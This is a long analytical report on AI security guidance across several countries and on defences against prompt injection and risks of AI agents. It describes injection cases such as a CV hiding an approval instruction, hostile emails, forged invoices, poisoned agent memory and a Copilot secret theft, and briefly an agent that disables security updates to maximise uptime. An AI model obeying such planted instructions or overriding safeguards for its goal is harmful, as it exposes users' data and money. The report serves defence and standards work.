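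Companies can also test these defences using the AI Safety Institute's guide to red teaming, which the subcommittee mentioned in its draft report, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ（案）* (2025).

The consultation drew 52 submissions, 38 from individuals and 14 from organisations including Fujitsu, Toshiba, Rakuten and the Japanese arms of Amazon Web Services and Cisco, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン」（案）に対して提出された意見及びその意見に対する総務省の考え方* (2026). The submissions show interest from companies that would have to apply the guideline, but not that they have applied it.

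NACS, an association of consumer advisers, wanted the ministry to go further. Its *「AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン（案）」に関する意見* (2026) argued that developers and providers should always carry out a minimum set of measures, and that these should eventually become compulsory, because consumers cannot easily see how AI works and so cannot protect themselves from data leaks or impersonation. It also asked for help desks, records of conversations and a way for users to save their own history. An insurer's customer who wanted to prove that the assistant had leaked a medical letter would need those records. NACS's objection is close to the one that some techUK members made to the British code, but it comes from the customer's side.

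The business group complained that the draft put off newer technologies until later. Its members were considering MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to tools. The group asked for regular updates, and the ministry replied that it would watch new threats and respond as necessary, but gave no timetable.

### South Korea: general guidance and manuals for machines

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published its AI Security Guidance on 10 December 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025), the guidance is for model developers, service providers and users. The ministry based it on domestic and foreign cases and on comments from agencies and industry. The ministry thought new guidance was needed because existing documents had focused largely on reliability.

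That is a gap because a model that answers reliably can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Addressing users is also unusual, since the UK chose not to issue guidance for consumers. Guidance for users helps much more if "users" means companies that can restrict what an assistant may do than if it means individual consumers.

The Asia Business Daily's *Security Guides for Shipping, Space, and Robotics Industries Released* reports that the ministry has also produced security manuals and checklists for smart ships, space and robotics with KISA, the country's internet security agency. The ministry wants companies to be ready for "physical AI", such as autonomous ships and robots, so the supplier of an insurance assistant does not need these manuals. The other four countries have little like this in their general guidance. Separate guidance for physical AI makes sense because an evasion attack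 on a ship's camera could cause a collision, while one on a chatbot produces a bad answer.

South Korean public bodies have struggled to put AI security into practice. Bizhankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026) reports that a leak of personal information and business ideas from a government start-up programme, together with more sophisticated attacks, had shifted the main concern about public-sector AI from how to use it to whether people can trust it. Suppliers can expect public customers to ask hard questions about security, whatever the guidance recommends. They should also check their duties under the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, because following the ministry's guidance would not be a substitute for meeting them.

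### Australia: a manual that changes every few months

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, maintains a general catalogue of security advice called the *Information security manual* (ISM, 2026). It is for chief information security officers, chief information officers, security professionals and managers of computer systems. Organisations apply it through their own risk management processes.

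The ISM is neither a law nor a certificate, as Cybernion's *What Is the ISM* (2026) explains, but it has more practical force than the guidance in Singapore or Japan because independent assessors in a government programme called IRAP measure systems against it. According to Cybernion, a vendor with an interest in companies taking these assessments seriously, an assessor would test the supplier's assistant against the manual's AI controls if it handled government data marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" or above. The Department of Home Affairs also directs federal agencies to the manual. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a 2026 advisory told agencies to follow the ISM and ASD's Essential Eight, a short list of basic defences, and advised them that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected.

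The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has changed the AI content of its Information Security Manual (ISM) in each of several recent editions. In December 2025 it revised a control based on OWASP's top ten risks for language model applications (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). In March 2026 it reorganised the manual's principles into six functions that match those of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It also added a principle, GOV-08, that makes the board of directors or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is secure, controllable and supervised by people (Australian Signals Directorate, *ISM March 2026 changes*, 2026). The June edition added four more controls that name AI. Another control, ISM-2074, covers a policy on how staff may use general-purpose AI, according to Policai's *ASD's Secure Cloud Blueprint points agencies toward AI usage policies* (2026).

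The board principle could help when a marketing department connects a chatbot without telling anyone, because directors have a reason to ask for a list of AI systems if they are accountable for every one. Directors cannot judge whether a database account has too many permissions, however. ASD seems to have allowed for this by recommending, in the same edition, that the chief information security officer report regularly to the board on current risks and how well controls work.

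The June edition also went beyond AI security. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes three roles for AI in the manual: a system to protect, a participant in writing software and a tool for defence. The ISM's AI controls therefore cover different subjects, and only those for the first role concern attacks on the AI system.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) gives more detailed advice on suppliers. It recommends putting security requirements in contracts and agreeing who is responsible for what. For example, the supplier could test each new version of the model, and the insurer could control access to its policy database. New Zealand's cyber agency also published the document. The risks it describes map to NIST's taxonomy and to MITRE ATLAS, so an engineer can look up the same attack in all three.

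ASD cites two surveys to show why this matters. In one, about 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, and in the other, 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. The first figure depends heavily on what counts as AI-related. It might include cases where an employee pasted a contract into a public chatbot, which a better-protected model would not have prevented.

ASD published guidance for small businesses on the security risks of AI on 14 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on managing cyber security risks* (2026). A firm of ten people has no chief information security officer, so it would be wise to start with this guidance rather than the ISM.

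### India: a list of what is in the system

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, buyers can check whether any of their software contains it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists an AI system's models, data and hardware. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) told organisations to require and maintain both lists, or something equivalent. India has specified what an AIBOM should contain in much more detail.

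CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, set out 19 minimum elements in version 2.0 of its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM*, dated 9 July 2025. The guidelines are mainly for government, the public sector, essential services and companies that export software or provide software services. The next table uses invented entries to show how the supplier might fill in most of the elements for the insurer's assistant.

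| Element | Example entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and type | ExampleLM 3.2, text generation | Model company |
| Model developer and licence | Example Models Ltd, commercial licence | Model company |
| Software dependencies | Email connector 2.4, database library 5.1 | Supplier |
| Data source and datasets | Public web text; 2,000 invented insurance claims, version 3 | Model company for the web text, supplier for the claims |
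| Input and output | Customer email and policy record; draft reply | Supplier |
| Intended usage | Drafting replies for staff to check | Supplier |
| Out-of-scope usage | Sending replies unchecked, deciding claims | Supplier |
| Security requirements | Encrypted storage, access only to the sender's policy | Supplier |
| Vulnerabilities | Open to indirect prompt injection, high severity | Both |
| Attestations | Digital signature on the list | Supplier |

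The remaining elements are algorithms, performance, hardware and environmental impact. CERT-In recommends that the list use an established format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX, so that software can read it.

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in version 5.1 of the database library:

1. The insurer's security team searches its lists and finds that the assistant uses that version.
2. The supplier publishes a short statement that gives the product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation.
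3. If the assistant is affected, the statement includes recommended actions. The insurer might disconnect the database until the supplier has a new version.
4. After the update, both companies correct their lists.

Without the list, the insurer would have to ask every software supplier whether it used the library, and some would not know.

The method works better for ordinary software components, which have version numbers and flaws recorded in public databases, than for the model. In CERT-In's example of a conventional program, a contractor writes the lists for a database and messaging services whose makers had provided none. The supplier of the assistant could not do the same for a model it only rents, because it can't see the training data. At the Singapore meeting, Wong said that users of closed models are "at the mercy" of the company that runs them when it comes to supply chain flaws.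 Many suppliers would probably learn no more than the table's entry "Public web text", which is too vague to help when somebody reports poisoned pages on a particular forum.

The 19 elements also omit some information a security team would want. None specifically covers the system prompt or the assistant's tools and permissions, which largely determine how much harm a prompt injection can do. CERT-In asks for the names, versions, formats and limitations of datasets but not the date of collection, which EN 304 223 recommends recording. A supplier could add these details in a few lines.

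CERT-In suggests including model weights in the AIBOM, along with scripts and settings, so that others can reproduce and verify the results. This is harmless for a model that anyone can download, but for a private model it would put the developer's most valuable asset in a file meant for customers. CERT-In does recommend encrypting the AIBOM and controlling access to it, but including only a hash of the weights would be safer.

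*CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (AZB & Partners, 2025) describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding, although CERT-In writes under "Recommendations" that an AIBOM "must" accompany every AI product supplied to government, public sector and essential services organisations. A public body can make the AIBOM compulsory by writing it into a tender, as CERT-In recommends, while a private insurer can decide whether to require one.

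Indian regulators have taken up software bills of materials (SBOMs), an older idea than AIBOMs. KPMG's *SBOM in India's regulatory landscape* (2025) cites documents from the securities regulator, the central bank and the power ministry. The central bank's advisory is evidence that regulators listen to CERT-In. It doesn't show that banks list their AI models, because it dates from November 2024, eight months before the version of CERT-In's guidelines that includes AIBOMs.

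### Selling one assistant in five countries

| Country | Main document | Written for | What gives it force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Guidelines and Companion Guide, October 2024 | System owners | Nothing beyond encouragement | A menu of 51 controls |
| Japan | Guideline on technical measures, March 2026 | AI developers and providers | Nothing beyond encouragement | Defences against prompt injection, divided by role |
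| South Korea | AI Security Guidance, December 2025 | Developers, service providers and users | It is guidance; the AI Basic Act is separate | Manuals for ships, space and robotics |
| Australia | ISM, September 2026 edition | Security officers and managers | Assessments of systems with government data | Accountability of the board |
| India | Guidelines with AIBOM, July 2025 | Public sector, essential services and software companies | Procurement contracts | 19 elements for an AIBOM |

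The countries borrow mostly from American sources and from OWASP. Singapore and Australia both use NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's top ten, and Japan's experts studied NIST, OWASP and the NCSC. ISO/IEC 27090 came out after all of these documents, so none of them could draw on its published text.

Because the guidance shares this origin, the supplier can do most of the work once. It could keep one AIBOM with the elements in India's guidance and offer it to Australian customers too. Its prompt injection tests would be useful in Japan and would complete part of Singapore's checklist. It would have to match its role to each country's terms, since it is an AI provider in Japan and a developer or integrator in India, while in Singapore the system owner is its customer. This is tedious, but no country's guidance forbids what another's recommends.

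Timing is harder to manage because the countries revise their guidance on different schedules. Australia's assessments use a manual that changed in December, March, June and September, while Japan has no fixed date for its next revision. Evidence the supplier prepared in May for an Australian assessment would be incomplete after the June changes. The supplier would do better to review its evidence for all five countries every quarter than to follow a separate schedule for each.

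iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports that ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advise boards to treat foreign ownership, control and influence over their AI providers as a cyber risk in its own right. The advice followed, but does not mention, an American government order that restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. The order illustrates the risk, since a customer can lose access to a model through a decision in another country, even if the system is well engineered and nobody has attacked it.

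An Australian board would face this question twice with a Singapore-based supplier that rents an American model. The supplier could offer a second model as a fallback, perhaps one that the customer runs on its own servers. It would then have to maintain two products, each with its own AIBOM and tests, because a filter and a system prompt that protect one model may fail with another.

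## Prompt injection: standards for a weakness without a reliable fix

On 8 December 2025, the day the adoption of EN 304 223 was completed, the UK's NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals who assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection and will have a similar remedy.

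### Why databases have a cure

Suppose the insurer's website has a box where staff type a surname to find a policy. A badly written program pastes whatever they type into a command and sends it to the database. Anyone who types part of a command instead of a surname can then change what the database does.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. Because the database has already parsed the command, it treats the surname only as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

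A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The model receives both instructions as one run of text and only predicts the next token. A label such as "the CV starts here" does not enforce a separation, because the model processes the label as part of the same text.

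David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't do this reliably, which makes it "inherently confusable". The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

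SQL injection also shows the harm that delayed protection can cause. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Better defaults eventually made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, and prompt injection has no equivalent default protection.

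### What the standards ask for

EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. But ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. That definition is broad enough to include indirect prompt injection, so several general provisions apply.

The NCSC groups its advice under four headings and aligns it with TS 104 223, the specification that became the European Standard. The advice does not cite provision numbers, so the table matches the two documents by subject.

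| NCSC heading | Main advice | Closest provisions in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Teach developers about the attack, and tell whoever owns the risk that no product removes it | Developers *shall* tell Operators about threats they cannot resolve (5.1.3-2); a higher level of risk will remain (5.1.3-4) |
| Secure design | Use ordinary code to limit what the system can do | Systems *shall* withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); permissions *shall* be only those the function requires (5.1.2-6) |
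| Make it harder | Mark outside text as data; be wary of lists of banned phrases | Developers, Operators and Data Custodians *shall* check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) |
| Monitor | Log inputs, outputs and tool use, and respond to failed calls | Operators *shall* log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) |

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand attacks, while 5.1.3-4 accepts that controls will not remove the risk. The two are consistent if "withstand" applies to the whole system and not to the model. The hidden sentence may mislead the recruiter's model, but the system has withstood the attack if the candidate gains little from it. This reading is close to the NCSC's position, and ETSI could help assessors by writing it into 5.1.2-2.

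The duty to sanitise inputs is harder to apply, because malicious emails can look like legitimate ones. An insurer might buy a filter and assume it has met the duty.

The standard's closest provision to a test for prompt injection is that developers *should* check that outputs do not give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1). That would cover a customer who manipulates a chatbot directly. But the usual attacker is a stranger, such as someone who sends the insurer a hostile email, and is probably neither an Operator nor an End-user.

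ETSI only recommends reading logs promptly, but the NCSC gives a good reason to do so. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it works.

The draft European standard for high-risk systems is more explicit about the attack and defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. CEN-CENELEC accepts that nobody can fully eliminate AI-specific risks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is honest, but when no technique is reliable, a provider could justify almost any filter unless the acceptance criteria are strict.

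ISO/IEC 27090 treats prompt injection as a separate threat, but it is guidance and sets no requirements that an assessor could find a system has failed. OWASP's top ten for language model applications has no requirements either, but it usefully separates prompt injection from "excessive agency", which rank first and third in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Although a recruiter can't prevent a model from being tricked, they can limit the harm by not letting it send interview invitations by itself.

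The NCSC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC all acknowledge a residual risk, but none of them says how much is acceptable. ETSI's acknowledgement is part of a non-binding recommendation about monitoring.

### Marking, training and filtering

The easiest defence is to mark outside text, for example by putting a customer's email inside tags or encoding it so that it looks different from the instructions. Microsoft found that this makes injection harder, and according to the NCSC even simple XML tags can help. Marking only reduces the risk, because the model can still follow instructions in the marked text.

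Developers can also train a model to rank instructions. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), by engineers at the software company Red Hat, reviews the results. One method labels each piece of text as a system instruction, a user instruction, data or output, and improved on the baseline by 15–18%. Another trains the model to put higher-ranking instructions first, and improved results by 10–63% depending on the test. Its success rate ranged from 72% to about 95% across tests.

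A defence that stops 95% of attempts is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 emails and reaches 99.4% at 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a near copy of a failed email will probably fail too, but a determined attacker will vary the wording.

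ASIDE is the method most like a parameterised query. Models turn each token into a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for data so that they differ systematically from those for instructions. The application decides which text is data, so the model doesn't have to infer it. However, the model still has to learn what the rotation means through extra training, so it may not always keep data and instructions separate, as a database does. Red Hat says the technique is not yet perfect.

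A filter is a second program, often another language model, that looks for hostile instructions before the main model reads the text. A list of forbidden phrases is nearly useless because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A filter model does better, but it has to be fast, so it is usually smaller than the model it protects and may miss a disguised instruction that the larger model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares filters to firewalls for badly written websites, which are a useful safety net but do not make the sites secure. The NCSC advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

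Published defences of all these kinds have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes obey a stranger and to limit what happens next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant to draft a reply to an email, giving the customer's renewal date. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

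1. A "privileged" model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: open the email, find the policy number, look up the policy, draft a reply, save the draft.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires reading the email, it calls a "quarantined" model that has no tools.
3. The quarantined model returns a policy number. The software stores it along with a record of where it came from, and the privileged model never sees it.
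4. Before each tool call, the software checks a rule written in code, such as "the policy must belong to the sender". If the check fails, it blocks the call.

Hidden instructions in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox to an outsider, because the program existed before any model read the email. They might make the quarantined model return a stranger's policy number, but the rule would catch that. They could also distort the draft's wording without any rule here detecting it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out the same limit for any assistant that writes an email from untrusted data.

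Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and office work. They record how many tasks the assistant completes and how often a planted instruction achieves the attacker's goal. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, modestly fewer than the 84% completed by a system without defences.

However, the test makes designs with a fixed plan look better than they are. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a paper mainly from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan or rules along the way. Real work is less predictable. If the billing system has moved to a new address, an assistant with a fixed plan will keep calling the old one.

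Good rules are also hard to write. CaMeL's rule for payments on AgentDojo roughly allows a transfer only if the user named the recipient and the recipient may see the details. Xiang and colleagues show that this is too strict when a user asks the assistant to pay a bill, because the account number comes from the invoice, not the user. The rule is also too loose when a user asks the assistant to pay Joe back for some flowers. Joe is the right recipient, but the assistant may look up the price on a web page where an attacker has planted a larger amount.

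*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a newer design that no adaptive attack defeated on the AgentDojo benchmark. That result assumed ideal rules for every task, so it shows what the design can achieve if someone can work out those rules.

### The CV again

A narrower system can manage with a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns and apply several of them to screening CVs. In the map-reduce pattern, the recruiter's system would work as follows:

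1. A model turns the job advertisement into criteria, such as years of experience and type of degree.
2. A separate copy of the model reads each CV, without tools and without seeing the others. It can return only values in a fixed format, such as a number of years or a score.
3. Ordinary software sorts the values and gives the recruiter the top ten.

If a separate copy of the model reads each CV and sees no others, a hidden sentence in one CV telling the model to reject everyone who worked for a certain company has no effect on other applicants. The copy also can't pass the sentence on through a field that accepts only a number.

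But the NCSC's candidate wanted to be approved, and this pattern doesn't prevent that. Instructions in the CV could still make the copy that reads it award full marks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that a candidate can also rise in the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That is true, but the manipulation could still displace another candidate. The recruiter could add a simple check by asking for the line in the CV that supports each value. A claim of twenty years' experience with no supporting line would then stand out.

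### Will better models make the risk tolerable?

The NCSC expects some risk from prompt injection to remain permanently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think system design can solve the problem for particular applications, though probably not for general-purpose agents built on current models. A third, more hopeful view is that models will improve until successful attacks are too rare to matter.

The evidence for defending through system design is weaker outside tidy benchmarks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two system-level controls on agents that work through a shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands. The controls were an imitation of CaMeL and Progent, which enforces rules about which tool calls to allow. Across five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each, neither control clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on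 three of the four models with usable figures. The only added defence that measurably helped was Meta-SecAlign, a set of Llama models trained to resist injection.

This supports the case for better models, but only to a limited extent. *INFUSE* restricts its conclusion to its own adaptations of the two controls. With 200 trials, a fall in successful attacks from 30% to 24% would also be hard to distinguish from chance. Rules are also hard to enforce in a shell, because commands that look harmless can be combined. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, one command that finds files and another that moves them could together put confidential documents on a public drive.

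Models do not necessarily become more resistant to prompt injection as AI advances. *AgentSys* (2026) observes that they become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions. Resistance seems to come from training that targets injection, so buyers should not assume that the newest model is the safest.

Restricting what an assistant can access may matter more than even a large improvement in its model. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year, and its assistant can read all 200,000 policies. A model that resists 95% of them fails 50 times. A model fifty times better fails once, but that one failure could expose every policy. If the database lets the assistant open only the sender's policy, the weaker model's 50 failures expose at most 50 policies.

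The NCSC's "never" is less certain than it sounds, since it rests on how current models work and David C writes only of "a good chance". A future model might separate instructions from data much better, but part of the problem would remain because assistants are supposed to act on some of what strangers write. Customers' emails are full of legitimate requests, whereas a surname entered in a database never needs to contain a command. Xiang and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an assistant to investigate a bug report that includes steps for reproducing the bug. Following the steps is the obvious way to do the job, but it may also run an attacker's program, a mistake that human programmers make too.

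For a narrow system such as the insurer's, design can make the risk tolerable now, and better models will reduce the number of distorted drafts that staff have to catch. A general-purpose agent with a shell and a mailbox has no comparable protection yet. For such agents, Xiang and colleagues set the more modest goal of making easy attacks fail and successful ones require more effort. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC's August 2026 advice on agents again relied on sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

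### A requirement that an assessor could check

In December 2025 The Record reported that attackers had used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Red Hat describes a rule of thumb, from the software engineer Tim Kellogg, that no system should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change things or send data out. A theft like the one through Copilot needs all three. An assessor could check for this combination in an afternoon, using the asset inventory that EN 304 223 already requires.

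The insurer's assistant has the first two, and would have the third if it sent replies without an employee's approval. For systems like this, ETSI could adopt the idea that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. David C found this idea in an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. ETSI might word the provision as follows: a system that has read content from an outside party *shall not* be able to take any action that party is not authorised to take.

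An assessor could test this without writing a single hostile email:

1. The assessor replaces the model with a simple program that requests whatever the assessor types.
2. The assessor opens an email from one customer and requests another customer's policy, a change of bank details and a message to an outside address.
3. The insurer passes only if the surrounding software refuses all three.

The verdict would not depend on the model or on the attacker's wording, so it would still hold after a model update or the invention of new attacks. The Record notes an acknowledgement in the discussion that the rule would "massively limit" what AI agents can do. An assistant that only drafts replies would lose little, but one that books travel from web pages would lose most of its purpose, so ETSI would probably have to allow exceptions.

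The test also can't detect a flattering CV score or a misleading draft, because the system is allowed to produce both. For these attacks, the supplier could report the share that succeeded, the number it tried, whether the attackers knew about the defences, and the share of ordinary tasks the system completed while under attack. The last figure matters because a defence can reduce successful attacks by making the assistant useless. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) divides the attack success rate by the share of tasks completed. An assistant that completes 80% of its tasks while 8% of attacks succeed scores 0.1, the same as one that completes 40% while 4% succeed. But an assistant that completes 1% of its tasks and resists every attack scores zero, the best possible result, so a buyer needs both figures as well as the ratio.

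A test in which no attack succeeds is stronger evidence if it includes more attacks. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the supplier can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level, it would need about 3,000 attacks with no successes. Neither result covers kinds of attack the testers did not think of, so the supplier would have to date its figures and repeat the tests with new attacks.

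## Security guidance for AI agents since 2025

The insurer's email assistant only drafts replies, and an employee decides whether to send them. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out itself, using tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment service. EN 304 223 covers agents only through its general provisions, so national agencies and industry bodies have been writing guidance specifically for agents since October 2025.

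### What changes when a model acts

Suppose the insurer uses an agent to pay the garages that repair customers' cars. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to a claim, finds the garage's bank details and orders the payment.

To make a payment, the agent needs credentials, the keys or passwords that the payment service accepts, and the service will carry out any order that comes with them. The agent also calls other tools, and their output can contain hostile instructions, just as an email can. It may keep notes between tasks, so a false note saved in March, such as "Hill Garage has changed banks", could misdirect a payment in June. It may also give part of the job to other agents, which may accept its results without checking them. An agent that follows a bad line in an invoice can make a payment or delete a file before anyone has looked at it, whereas an employee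 can correct a draft reply before sending it.

The discussion paper *Securing Agentic AI*, by Singapore's CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents. For example, an access rule can establish that an agent is allowed to pay a particular garage, but not whether it is paying for a genuine repair or because of an instruction hidden in a PDF.

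### Singapore's method, applied to the invoice agent

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), is an addendum to the country's 2024 guidelines. CSA consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and released the final version on 17 June 2026. Under the addendum, system owners assess an agent's risks based on what it can do, for example by mapping its workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness. They then choose from controls for the whole life cycle. CSA's worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

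The same method works for an agent that pays invoices. The insurer would list the steps, note who could influence each one, and look for a route from untrusted text to a powerful tool. The entries below are illustrative.

| Step | Who can influence it | Worst outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Anyone who knows the email address | Hidden instructions reach the agent | A separate model without tools reads it and returns only a claim number, a garage and an amount |
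| 2. Match it to a claim | Whoever wrote the invoice | The insurer pays for a repair that never happened | Read-only access to open claims; ordinary code compares the amount with the estimate |
| 3. Find the bank details | Anyone who can edit the supplier register | A thief's account is on file | The agent cannot edit the register |
| 4. Order the payment | Anyone who influenced steps 1 to 3 | The money is gone | A credential that works for one payment; an employee approves large ones |
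| 5. Save notes for next time | Whoever wrote the invoice | A later payment goes wrong | No free text from invoices in the agent's memory |

The most dangerous route runs from step 1 to step 4. A stranger with a convincing forged invoice could collect the money if the agent took the bank details from the invoice. If the agent uses the register instead, the money goes to the real garage, which can return it. The attacker would then have to get the register changed, so an employee should confirm every change by phoning the garage on a number the insurer already had.

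Step 5 is easy to overlook. The harm might come months after the hostile invoice, when nobody would connect the two.

A map covers only the routes its author thought of, and an agent that makes its own plans may find another. For example, it might email the accounts department to ask for a change to the register. The insurer can prevent this by fixing the order of the steps in ordinary code, but it may then not need an agent for such a routine job.

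### Joint guidance from six agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents it had written with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), sorts the risks into five groups.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | It can edit the supplier register |
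| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | The software checks permissions only at start-up, so an old "yes" still counts |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in harmful or unexpected ways | Told to clear a backlog, it stops querying odd amounts |
| Structure | Failures spread between agents and tools | A second agent treats a wrong match as a fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause | Four agents handled the payment, and each log shows a fragment |

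To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies describe an agent that manages purchasing:

1. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it launches the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on its output.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains all of the agent's privileges.
4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

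The behaviour group goes furthest beyond the older standards because it includes harm with no attacker, whereas EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 concentrate on attacks. In the agencies' example, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this means the insurer should not let an agent pay anyone. But the agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. This would be unnecessary if everyone followed the strictest advice, so the agencies probably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

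They also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including dropping a process that has little value. This is good advice for the insurer. If most garages can send invoices in a standard electronic format, an ordinary program can check and pay the invoices, and it won't follow instructions written in the "comments" field.

### The other texts and their status

The payment card industry's security council published *Security Considerations for AI Systems* in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* that the recommendations are advisory and that the council's existing requirements take precedence. The council recommends "least agency", which limits what a system can do as well as what it can see. It also advises against combining sensitive data, outside contact and untrusted input in one system, much as Kellogg's rule of thumb does.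 If a workflow needs all three, the organisation should divide the work among agents with different permissions. This helps only if the agents pass each other restricted data, such as an amount and a date, rather than the full text of an invoice.

The council calls for explicit human approval of any action involving cardholder data that an agent can read in clear text. If a shop's refund agent sees full card numbers, a person would need to approve every refund. The shop could presumably avoid this by giving the agent a substitute number that only the payment provider can convert back to a card number, and this would also be safer.

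ETSI has no separate standard for agents. Scott Cadzow, who chairs its AI security committee, titled a talk scheduled for 20 October 2026 "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI", as listed in ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026). A talk is not a formal decision by ETSI, but the claim is reasonable if "baseline" means a minimum. The standard requires least privilege and logs, both of which an agent needs, but does not cover how long an agent's credentials should last or how one agent may delegate work to another. The six agencies include the standard in their further reading but describe the relevant standards as immature.

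They also list OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* at the back of the guidance, where it is easy to overlook. In the main text, they discuss only MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models, and warn that these may miss attacks unique to agents. A security team that uses the guidance for threat modelling should therefore start with the newer list. NIST has contributed little so far, since its AI overlays mention agents but are still at the outline stage.

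The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun work on a recommendation for autonomous agents. ITU-T's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* (2026) lists four Chinese companies (China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom and ZTE) and the South Korean research institute ETRI as supporters. The recommendation will cover how an agent starts up, how it operates and how its security is monitored.

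| Text | Latest step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Voluntary standard with general requirements |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Published May 2026 | Advice |
| Singapore's addendum | Final version, June 2026 | Advice |
| Payment card council's guidance | Published October 2026 | Advice |
| NIST's AI overlays | Outline of one volume, January 2026 | None yet |
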